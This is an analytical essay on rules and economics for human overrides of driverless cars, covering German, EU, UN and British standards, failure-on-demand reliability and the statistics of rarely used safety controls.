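The government expected early driverless cars to struggle where human drivers negotiate or sensibly bend a rule. Its examples include a traffic light stuck on red, and a faulty car that could still reach the next lay-by so that passengers need not get out on the hard shoulder. It excluded sudden hazards, which the car must handle alone, and the early crashes support that distinction.

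Parliament's transport committee strengthened the government's draft, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). The draft let only the supervisor deactivate the car, and the committee extended that power to the occupants. It also added the occupants' safety to the definition of the minimal risk condition, which had mentioned only the safety of other road users and third parties. Read literally, the draft required the supervisor to release a proposed manoeuvre as soon as she had enough data to judge the situation, even if the manoeuvre was unsafe. The committee required her to assess the manoeuvre first and release it only if it was safe.

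### What Germany expected to pay

The German government estimated that the whole scheme would cost businesses about €10.8 million a year, plus a one-time €2 million. Operators would pay €10.5 million of the annual cost, including roughly €7 million for staff, and manufacturers would pay the remaining €300,000. Public authorities would spend another €1.6 million a year.

If each employee cost a hypothetical €70,000 a year, €7 million would pay for 100 people, enough to staff about 24 positions around the clock. The government evidently expected a small industry. It also assumed that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

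These figures include paperwork such as applications for operating areas. The draft gives no separate cost for the override and no estimate of the harm that supervisors would prevent. The full entry on costs in the committee's report is "Wurden nicht erörtert" (were not discussed).

### Who must prove that it works

A German manufacturer has to assess the vehicle's risks, show that its radio link is secure enough and protect its electronics against attack. It must also give the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, a binding declaration that the vehicle has all the required functions. The authority then grants the operating permit.

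The German government did not want to slow the technology down, so it wrote that a manufacturer's declaration should be enough for a transitional period where the authority could not yet test a requirement. A company could therefore have obtained a permit partly on the basis of its own declaration.

A separate authority approves the operating area, and the vehicle's registered keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties. Area approval can reduce the need for overrides. The draft suggests excluding places where a car cannot follow the traffic rules, such as some level crossings without barriers. An authority can also revoke an approval, and an appeal does not delay the revocation, so the authority can quickly take a badly performing fleet off the road.

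### The European Union's approval rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the technical rules for type approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Type approval means that an authority must approve a design before the company can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The EU rules leave more decisions about the override to the manufacturer than German law does. According to Kröger and Brettin, the manufacturer decides whether a "remote intervention operator" is part of its safety concept. If so, the vehicle must show the operator the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings so that the operator can judge the situation. The operating manual must explain how to take over after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the manufacturer writes the procedure.

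Before a vehicle leaves a minimal risk condition, the ADS's own checks "or/and" an on-board or remote operator must confirm that the cause is gone. Under that wording, a car could resume driving without human confirmation. The technical standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes operation. Kröger and Brettin do not discuss what the EU regulation requires for passenger stops or for access by emergency services.

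Germany's Road Traffic Act accepts an EU type approval instead of a German operating permit, but separately requires the vehicle to have the functions listed in the Act. On a literal reading, an EU-approved robotaxi must still let its passengers deactivate it on German roads.

The European Commission amended its rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Since 2022, the EU had approved driverless vehicles only in small series, with no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 24 March 2026 and removed the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Robotaxis apparently remain under the cap, which is lower than the 2,500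 a year that American regulators allowed Zoox.

The drafters' stated reason was that technical and regulatory progress since 2022 had made large-scale deployment possible. Valet parking is also a sensible place to start, because a car that stops unexpectedly in a car park is unlikely to delay an ambulance or cause a high-speed crash.

### The new UN regulation

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The site lists it as number 185. New UN regulations normally take effect some months after the vote, so this one will probably do so in early 2027.

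GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the proposal as uniform provisions for approving vehicles, including cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. Manufacturers will therefore have to satisfy an approval authority before sale, as they do under the EU's rules. In Germany, a UN approval might replace the national operating permit, since the Road Traffic Act accepts comparable approvals under rules that apply there. The Act's requirement that supervisors and occupants be able to deactivate the vehicle would still apply.

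The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, covers cars that still have a driver. The German Act also treats such cars separately. Their drivers may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over, and they must be able to override or deactivate the system by hand at any time. An override is easy to provide in these cars because they already have a steering wheel and a person to use it.

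The table sorts the main requirements for vehicles without a driver.

| Source | Requirement | Kind | Who must show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Act | Supervisor and occupants can deactivate the vehicle at any time | Capability | Manufacturer |
| German Act | A deactivated or disconnected vehicle stops in as safe a place as possible | Outcome | Manufacturer |
| German Act | The supervisor is a natural person | Staffing rule | Registered keeper |
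| EU regulation | Remote operators, if the manufacturer uses them, can see the cabin and surroundings | Capability, though it in effect requires cameras | Manufacturer |
| EU regulation | The ADS or an operator confirms that the cause of a stop has gone | Procedure | Manufacturer |
| UN resolution of 2018 | A person can deactivate the vehicle | Capability | Nobody; it is a recommendation to governments |

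Rules can reasonably prescribe a capability here, because companies can provide it in different ways and an authority can test it. But the test has to resemble the emergency, because a supervisor who can stop one car in an empty test area has not shown that she can deal with 50 cars during a power cut.

The safe stop required in Germany is difficult to guarantee. If the radio link breaks after the supervisor approves a manoeuvre into the oncoming lane, the car must find a safe place to stop by itself, even though it asked for help because it couldn't resolve the situation alone. Brettin and colleagues described a similar gap for remote driving through roadworks. Since the German car carries out the manoeuvre itself, it may be able to finish passing the obstacle before it stops, but the authority would need to see that tested.

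### Why early vehicles may need people

Kröger and Brettin's August 2026 paper makes the most detailed case for keeping people available after a privately owned car has stopped. They took five of their nearly 30 reasons a car might perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and traced what might happen next. In two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, they built trees of yes-or-no questions, each starting from a cause such as a failed power supply.

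In most of the cases, the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. The paper therefore raises the question of whether such cars need continuous outside monitoring. The cases where the car would have kept driving are awkward for German law, because a car that doesn't recognise its own problem may never alert the supervisor.

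Many of the branches ended with the car going back onto the road for a while, sometimes with a partly defective ADS, because staying put was riskier. Someone has to decide whether to move the car, and moving it can add to the danger. A damaged car on a motorway might swerve into a faster lane, or the remote link might drop halfway through the move. Drivers behind who have got used to a stationary car may also be confused when it suddenly moves.

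A remote operator gets most of her information from the stopped car itself, possibly from the sensors that failed. If they don't tell her enough, somebody has to go to the car and look. According to the paper, Swiss rules allow only a driver on the spot to move the vehicle out of a minimal risk condition when the automated driving system (ADS) cannot do so.

Kröger and Brettin conclude that some of these stops are bound to happen while the technology is spreading, which "seems to make" both remote and on-site intervention indispensable. That conclusion is reasonable, and the Wuhan outage and the San Francisco power cut support it. But their own evidence is thin, because the trees include no probabilities and so show that a car might need a person but not how often. Robotaxi fleets also differ from private cars, since they have their own field crews but can have many vehicles stranded at once.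 Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder might not have room for several of them.

They also propose an alternative to better overrides. If a car's emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable place and nobody could resolve the situation, perhaps the car should not drive there at all. A company could keep its cars off a bridge without a shoulder until they could reliably cross it, even with a fault. The company would lose some trips, but no one would have to rescue a car from the middle of the bridge.

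### Whether the rules freeze the design

One argument against requiring a human override is that the rule may outlast the need for it. Germany requires a supervisor for every driverless vehicle, however good the vehicle becomes. If a future car could choose a safe place to stop and a safe way to continue better than any remote supervisor, the supervisor would add expense and delay and give attackers a way to interfere with the car. The requirement might also lead companies to develop software that presents choices to a supervisor instead of improving the car's ability to solve the problem itself.

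Kröger and Brettin give this view some support. They find it paradoxical to bring people back to make up for the weaknesses of a technology meant to remove human error. They think a better ADS could check its own condition and largely plan its own way out of a stop. They see doing without outside help as the long-term goal, although better systems will cost more and some uncertainty will remain. Motional's experience with stationary obstacles also suggests that the need for outside help can shrink quickly.

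Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a paper from the German digital industry association, calls for technical supervision that works in practice as fleets grow. It also argues that adding neighbouring roads to an operating area should not require a new approval each time. Both requests are compatible with requiring supervisors for self-driving cars.

The objection to requiring rarely used overrides is strongest against rules that name a specific device, which the German Act does not do. A company can replace the passenger's button or the supervisor's software whenever it finds something better. If its cars rarely need help, one supervisor can oversee many of them, so the cost of supervision per car falls as the automation improves. The Act does require the supervisor to be a person. Letting a company hold that role would make staffing easier, but it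 would remove the personal responsibility that the drafters wanted.

A review date is a better safeguard. The government's draft provided for an evaluation after 2023 and, if necessary, another by 2030. The Act also requires the vehicle's keeper to record every deactivation, released manoeuvre and command sent from outside, which is useful evidence for such a review. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt can collect these records to monitor safety. American companies refused to give Senator Markey comparable figures.

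If records showed that supervisors almost never rejected a certain kind of manoeuvre, and that those manoeuvres were completed safely, Germany could let the car perform them without asking. It should be slower to drop the deactivation requirement, because deactivation is also meant for failures that nobody has foreseen. A low count of deactivations would not be enough to justify dropping it, since supervisors may have missed times when they should have acted. The keeper must also store data on near-crashes and disruptions, which regulators can check for such cases before they change the rule.

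## Whether a rarely used override is worth its cost

Germany required an override without estimating how much harm it would prevent. The California DMV expected its 2026 rules to cost the state $2.7 million in the first year and $2.2 million a year afterwards, but did not estimate their benefits in dollars. Comparing costs with benefits therefore means guessing at several inputs. The comparison is still useful because some guesses affect the result far more than others.

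### The sum for one vehicle

A vehicle-year is one vehicle in service for one year. The net benefit of an override per vehicle-year is:

*(demand rate × chance the override works × harm averted per success) − (rate of false activations × harm from each) − cost of building, staffing and testing*

The chance that the override works includes the chance that somebody tries it at all.

In a hypothetical case, an override costs $200 per vehicle-year, works 90% of the times it is needed and averts $1 million of harm each time it works. If we ignore false activations for now, it breaks even when it is needed once in 4,500 vehicle-years, because $200 ÷ (0.9 × $1,000,000) is 1 in 4,500. At that rate, a single car would almost certainly be scrapped without ever needing it. A company with 3,000 cars would need it about once every 18 months and would pay $900,000 for it over that period.

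The figure of $1 million is far too high for an ordinary stall, such as a car that holds up a bus. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, so an override that averts $1 million in harm each time it succeeds would have to prevent a death about once in every 14 successes. That might be right for cars that block an ambulance with a dying patient inside.

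### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Break-even demand rate | In a fleet of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,500 vehicle-years | Every 18 months |
| Cost of $50 | 1 in 18,000 | Every 6 years |
| Cost of $800 | 1 in 1,125 | Every 4½ months |
| Works on 45% of demands | 1 in 2,250 | Every 9 months |
| Averts $100,000 per success | 1 in 450 | Every 8 weeks |
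| Averts $10 million per success | 1 in 45,000 | Every 15 years |
| One false activation per 100 vehicle-years, each costing $5,000 | 1 in 3,600 | Every 14 months |

Whether an override is worth its cost depends most on the harm it averts and how often it is needed, because an estimate of either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A company can estimate its costs much more closely. Improving an override that already works 90% of the time can lower the break-even demand rate by at most a tenth, but an override that works only 10% of the time must be needed nine times as often as the 90% one to break even.

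The average harm when a car needs the override is hard to estimate because a few cases may account for nearly all of it. Suppose that 99 cases in 100 cause $500 of delay and the other causes $5 million of harm, for an average of about $50,000. A company that has recorded 50 cases has a 60% chance of having seen only the $500 delays. It would then estimate the average at $500, a hundredth of the true figure, and conclude that the override is justified only if each car needs it about once every two years. At the true average, once in about 230 vehicle-years would be enough.

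The success rate should also give more weight to demands where more harm is at stake. An override might work 95% of the time on quiet days but only 40% of the time on days when many cars need help at once. If half of the total harm occurs on those bad days, the override would avert only about two-thirds of the harm. Yet the success rate calculated from a log with nearly all its entries from quiet days would be close to 95%.

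A staffed telephone line costs less per car as the fleet grows. With six people always on duty, at a hypothetical $2.5 million a year, it adds about $830 a year per car for a fleet of 3,000 but only about $83 for a fleet of 30,000. The cost per car of built-in equipment doesn't depend on fleet size, apart from any discount for buying in bulk. If a steering wheel and pedals cost a hypothetical $800 and the car lasts five years, they add $160 a year per car.

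False activations can be harmless or very expensive. If each car needs the override once in 1,000 vehicle-years and the other assumptions are unchanged, the benefit is $900 per vehicle-year, or $700 after costs. If a mistaken stop causes $20 of delay, each car could have 35 a year before the override did more harm than good. But if one mistaken stop in 1,000 also caused a crash costing $1 million, the average harm per stop would rise to $1,020, and each car could have only about two every three years.

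The calculation should count the risk of a deliberate attack on the whole fleet separately. If an attack that did $100 million of damage had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it would add $100,000 to the yearly cost, or $33 per car in a fleet of 3,000. Nobody has a good estimate of that probability. If it were 1 in 50, the attack would add $667 per car, enough to make an override no longer worth its cost even if it otherwise comfortably was.

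### What zero uses prove

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars runs for a year and nobody needs the override. The true rate of need could still be much higher than the company might expect, so the year's record does not show that the override is a waste of money.

If demands occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* vehicle-years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", under which zero events in *n* trials give an upper limit of 3/*n* on the event rate with 95% confidence. If there are no demands in 3,000 vehicle-years, the upper limit is one per 1,000 vehicle-years, which is four and a half times the break-even rate in the example.

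The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a company would see a year without demands less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the limit. If the rate were exactly at break-even, the company would have a 51% chance of a year without demands, so such a year is hardly evidence against the override.

The company would need 13,500 vehicle-years without a demand to show with the same confidence that the rate is below break-even. This fleet would take four and a half years to accumulate that many. If one demand occurred, the company would need about 21,000 vehicle-years in total.

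The rule also depends on assumptions that robotaxis often violate:

- **Constant conditions.** A year in Phoenix says little about Boston in winter, and a software update can change the rate overnight.
- **Independence.** A regional power cut affects every car in a city at once. For that kind of event, 3,000 cars in one city for one year provide one observation, a single city-year. Zero power cuts in one city-year are compatible with up to three a year.
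- **Complete records.** The company has to count every demand, including those on which nobody tried the override.

The last assumption is the weakest. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used its freeway movement tool outside training, but this only limits how often the tool is used, not how often it is needed. If people try an override in one of every ten situations that call for it, zero uses in 3,000 vehicle-years are consistent with a need arising as often as once per 100 vehicle-years. The California DMV's immobilisation reports will fill only part of this gap, because they leave out most cars that eventually drive on by themselves.

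### What Waymo's test drivers prevented

Better evidence of benefit comes from cases where someone intervened and an engineer worked out what would have happened otherwise. Waymo published a large set of these cases in 2020, but they involve cars and software from 2019, so they can't show how often a current robotaxi needs help.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator disengaged the automated driving system, Waymo could feed the car's recorded speed, position and sensor data into the software the car had been running and simulate the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have braked or swerved. Waymo then checked whether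 the two would still have touched.

Of the 47 contacts, 18 happened on the road and 29 were simulated. The operator had prevented contact on the road in 27 of the simulated cases and made it milder in the other two. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated. In one of those simulations, a car was coming the wrong way late at night. The Waymo braked to a stop in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause a severe injury.

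More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so the 29 contacts came from more than 29,000 disengagements, most of them routine. Anyone who judged the operators' value by how often they took over would have overestimated it about a thousandfold. People who judge emergency overrides by how often they are used usually underestimate their value.

Waymo assessed its own product with its own models of human behaviour, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The simulations used a single predicted response for each road user, although real drivers vary, and a slightly slower reaction could turn a near miss into a crash. Even so, Waymo had little reason to invent crashes that its software would have caused, so the simulations are fairly good evidence that attentive people prevented some crashes.

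The operators were expensive if safety was their only benefit. If an operator costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, they would have cost about $12 million over 6.1 million miles, or roughly $420,000 for each contact they prevented or softened, and most of those were minor bumps. Waymo also employed them to test the software, so only part of that cost was for safety. These contacts developed within seconds, and only someone already watching the road could have prevented them. A remote employee or a passenger with a stop button would have missed nearly all of them, so the simulations do not justify remote or passenger overrides.

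### Why rare use makes an override less reliable

A driver who uses her brakes every few minutes quickly notices when they start to fail, but nobody notices a broken emergency control until somebody tests it or needs it. Industrial safety engineers have a standard way of dealing with such hidden faults.

The functional safety standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions. It treats a function as "low demand" if people need it no more than once a year. For such a function, *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) explains, the usual measure is the average share of time during which the function is unavailable. A simple version takes three steps:

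1. Let hidden faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and let *T* be the number of years between tests.
2. At a time *t* after the last test, the chance that a fault has arisen is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when faults are rare.
3. A demand can come at any point between tests, so the probability of failure on demand is the average of λ*t* from 0 to *T*, which is λ*T*/2.

A hidden fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests, so it goes undetected for half the interval. If a control develops one hidden fault in 50 years, its probability of failure on demand is roughly 1% with yearly tests and 5% with tests every five years. The exact formula in *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) gives 0.99% and 4.8%, so the approximation slightly overstates the probability.

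It also assumes that the test finds every fault and that the company repairs the control immediately. Many tests are partial. A car can check every night that a switch has power and that its radio responds, but this doesn't show whether the switch would stop the car. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) splits faults into those that any test can find and those that only a full test can find. If a monthly self-check finds half the faults and a full test is done every five years, the probability of failure in the example is about 2.5%. The self-check halves the risk, but a full test every year reduces it considerably more.

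IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels, and the lowest level allows a probability of failure between 1% and 10%. Higher levels demand better hardware and stricter maintenance. Jahanian (2025) points out in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* that choosing too high a level wastes money and too low a level compromises safety. A cabin stop button that fails 1% of the time would be good enough for most purposes in the break-even example.

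People are probably less reliable than the hardware. An officer who took an online course two years ago may not remember that the car ignores the gear selector until the company authorises manual mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company answers in time on 98% of demands, the officer knows what to do on 80% and the hardware works on 99%. If these are independent, the override works on 78% of demands. Testing the hardware only every five years would lower this to about 75%, whereas better instructions on the car door might raise it to 90% or more. An override can therefore be mediocre even if its hardware is certified as highly reliable.

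### When the override needs the computer it overrides

The most serious threat to reliability is a fault that disables both the ADS and the override. Engineers often estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each safeguard. Jahanian stresses that this works only if the safeguards are independent of each other and of the event.

Cars in a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 stop in dangerous places 100 times a year. The ADS fails to clear the road in ten of those cases, and the override fails 5% of the time it is used. If the failures are independent, an average of one car is stranded every two years. But if the computer has crashed in two of the ten cases and the override needs that same computer, both of those cars are stranded, along with an average of 0.4 of the other eight. That makes 2.4 a year, nearly five times the first estimate. More frequent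 testing wouldn't help with the two crashed computers, because the override worked until the computer failed.

Jahanian's paper concerns functions that limit harm after a dangerous event, such as smoke extraction after a fire in a road tunnel. Moving a stalled car out of an ambulance's way is one such function. He recommends listing the parts that several functions share and working out which functions remain available under every combination of working and broken parts. His tunnel has ten such parts and therefore 1,024 combinations. A robotaxi company could do the same with its phone network, its staff, and the car's low-voltage power and main computer. It would learn whether five ways of moving a car all depend on one radio.

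### Paying for tests, drills and separate hardware

A company can use the same calculation to decide how much to spend on reliability. Suppose a full test of the control costs $15 per car. Testing every year rather than every five years then costs $12 more per vehicle-year and cuts the probability of failure by four percentage points. With $1 million at stake, that reduction is worth about $9 at the break-even rate of one demand in 4,500 vehicle-years, so yearly testing isn't quite worthwhile. At one demand in 1,000 vehicle-years, it is worth $40, and the company should clearly pay for yearly testing.

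The best interval comes from minimising the cost of testing plus the expected harm from hidden faults:

*T* = √(2 × cost of a test ÷ (demand rate × harm averted × λ))

This gives a test interval of about two and a half years at the lower demand rate and 15 months at the higher one. Because of the square root, a fourfold error in the demand rate changes the interval only by a factor of two, so a company can choose a sensible test schedule with only a rough idea of how often people need the override. Robotaxis return to a depot regularly, so a full test might cost much less than $15.

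Drills cost more. If a city with 1,000 robotaxis trains 2,000 officers and firefighters for an hour a year, at $60 an hour each, it spends $120,000, or $120 per vehicle per year. That is over half of the $200 in the break-even example, and a company that counts only its own costs will leave it out.

Drills can also measure how well the override works, because a crew that phones the company, unlocks a real car and drives it away has tested every step together. The rule of three applies to these trials too, so an override that works in 30 trials out of 30 could still have a failure probability of about 10%. A company needs about 300 consecutive successes to claim that the probability is no more than 1%. Real emergencies will never provide that many trials, but a large fleet could run 300 drills in a year, preferably with some at night and some when the phone lines are busy.

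Separate hardware removes the shared fault. If an independent controller costs $300 and lasts five years, a fleet of 3,000 cars would cost $180,000 a year to equip. In the earlier example, this would reduce the number of stranded cars from 2.4 a year to 0.5, at about $95,000 per stranding prevented. That would be worth paying if many of those cars stood on railway tracks, but not if nearly all of them blocked a delivery bay.

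### Three standards for deciding

Even people who agree on the numbers can disagree on whether to require the override, because safety law uses different standards in different fields.

Under cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth adopting if its benefits exceed its costs. The US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* requires an economic analysis for every proposed and final rule. It sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, an override that costs a fleet of 3,000 cars $600,000 a year has to prevent one death about every 24 years, or injury and delay of equal value, to cover its cost.

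British law favours safety. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the sacrifice and the risk. The employer must prove the disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes this passage in *ALARP "at a glance"*.

Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an inspector divides the cost by the benefit and compares the result with a "disproportion factor". HSE has no formula for the factor, but its guidance for inspectors mentions rules of thumb of 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks to the public. In the break-even example, the override would be required at one demand in 9,000 vehicle-years with a factor of 2, and at one in 45,000 with a factor of 10.

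HSE's worked example involves an event even less likely than most situations that call for an override. A chemical plant has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, or one in 4,000 over its 25-year life. Removing the risk is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. If that is multiplied by 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. HSE does not accept the low chance of an explosion as a reason to spend nothing.

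The British test is less strict in money terms than it looks. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. This is about $2.9 million, assuming $1.30 to the pound, or roughly a fifth of the American figure. For an override whose main benefit is saving lives, a British factor of 5 would therefore give about the same answer as ordinary American cost-benefit analysis. The comparison is rough because the two governments calculate their values differently.

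The British rules on proof could matter more than the disproportion factor. HSE does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a statutory duty, or against established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. It also expects the company to vary its assumptions. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a result that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than threefold is not convincing. Estimates of the harm an override averts could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a company could rarely prove that the cost of a $200 override was grossly disproportionate. HSE's guidance concerns workplaces and industrial plant, so applying it to robotaxis is an analogy.

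The third standard does not depend on cost or frequency of use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires machinery to have an emergency stop unless the stop would not reduce the risk. It excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules, so it too can serve only as a model for self-driving cars.

| Standard | When it would require the override | Break-even rate in the example |
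|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Benefits exceed costs | 1 in 4,500 vehicle-years |
| British test, factor of 2 | Costs are no more than twice the benefits | 1 in 9,000 |
| British test, factor of 10 | Costs are no more than ten times the benefits | 1 in 45,000 |
| EU machinery rule | The stop would lessen the risk | None |

The machinery rule works well for a cheap device with an obvious purpose. A factory does not have to prove how often a sleeve will catch in a press before fitting an emergency stop button. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi should have a passenger stop, because it costs little and lessens the risk in a moving car. The rule would work badly for a staffed hotline or a steering wheel, because almost any expense could "lessen the risk" slightly.

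Copying the rule unchanged for self-driving cars could also be dangerous. The Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a function that lets a remote supervisor stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. This makes sense for a warehouse robot, because stopping it is nearly always safe. On public roads, the same rule could leave hundreds of cars stopped in traffic if a mobile network failed.

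Of the three tests, the British one seems to fit expensive overrides best. The people at risk from a stalled robotaxi did not choose the risk, the company controls most of the evidence, and the main inputs are too uncertain for a simple cost-benefit comparison to settle a close case. A modest factor of 2 or 3 would allow for this without requiring companies to pay for every conceivable backup.

### Spending the money on the ADS instead

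An override could pass all of these tests and still be a poor use of money if the same sum would avert more harm elsewhere. The obvious alternative is to improve the ADS. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars causes $3 million of harm a year through driving errors, and the company spends $600,000 on software that removes a fifth of those errors. The software averts enough harm to cover its cost in the first year and keeps working afterward with perhaps a little maintenance, while the override costs $600,000 every year. If the fleet grows to 30,000 cars, the equipment and tests for the override might cost $6 million a year, but the company can copy the improved software to the new cars almost for free.

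This objection applies to many known problems, such as the delays to Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights, and to collisions that develop within seconds.

However, this example assumes that spending on software is unusually productive. A company with a hypothetical engineering budget of $1 billion a year has presumably already made the cheapest improvements. Another $600,000 would increase that budget by 0.06%, which is unlikely to remove a fifth of all driving errors on its own. The override should be compared with the least valuable $600,000 already in the budget. A first override may well be worth more than that, because a company that has none can start with the simplest and most useful features.

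The benefits of spending on the automated driving system (ADS) are also hard to measure. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, use a rate of about one death per 74 million miles for American driving. At that rate, a fleet that covered 150 million miles a year would have about two deaths a year. If new software reduced the rate by 10%, the company would need many years of data to distinguish the improvement from luck. Someone who rejects an override because its benefit is uncertain should be equally sceptical of the software.

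Spending on the automated driving system (ADS) and spending on an override address different failures. Engineers can fix problems they have found, or similar ones. An override can help the first time a new problem appears, if a person at the scene understands the problem and the control doesn't depend on the broken part. Koopman and Widen don't discuss overrides, but they point out that every car in a fleet runs the same computer driver, so a faulty update, a power cut or an overloaded mobile network can cause many failures at once. Extra spending on the ADS makes such failures less likely but doesn't help cars that are already stuck.

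They also argue that reducing total harm is not enough if the remaining harm falls on a different group. Software that prevents bumps between cars mostly benefits passengers and other drivers, whereas a car that blocks an ambulance harms a patient who never chose to ride in it. A larger saving on bumper repairs does not obviously make up for that. They expect some of the public to object to a recurring kind of loss that a company could have reduced at reasonable cost, even when total harm has fallen.

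If a legislature drops an override requirement, the company can spend the $600,000 on advertising or cheaper fares instead of the ADS. The objection would be much stronger if the company had to commit to a particular improvement, such as keeping its cars out of level crossings, and show that the improvement averted more harm than the override would have.

As an ADS improves, the case for some overrides will eventually weaken. If the override in the example is needed once in 1,000 vehicle-years, it prevents $900 of harm per vehicle-year, well above its $200 cost. If better software reduces the need to once in 10,000 vehicle-years, it prevents only $90. The company should then look for a cheaper version, or drop the override if the law allows. Before doing so, it should check that the override is needed less often, not just used less often.
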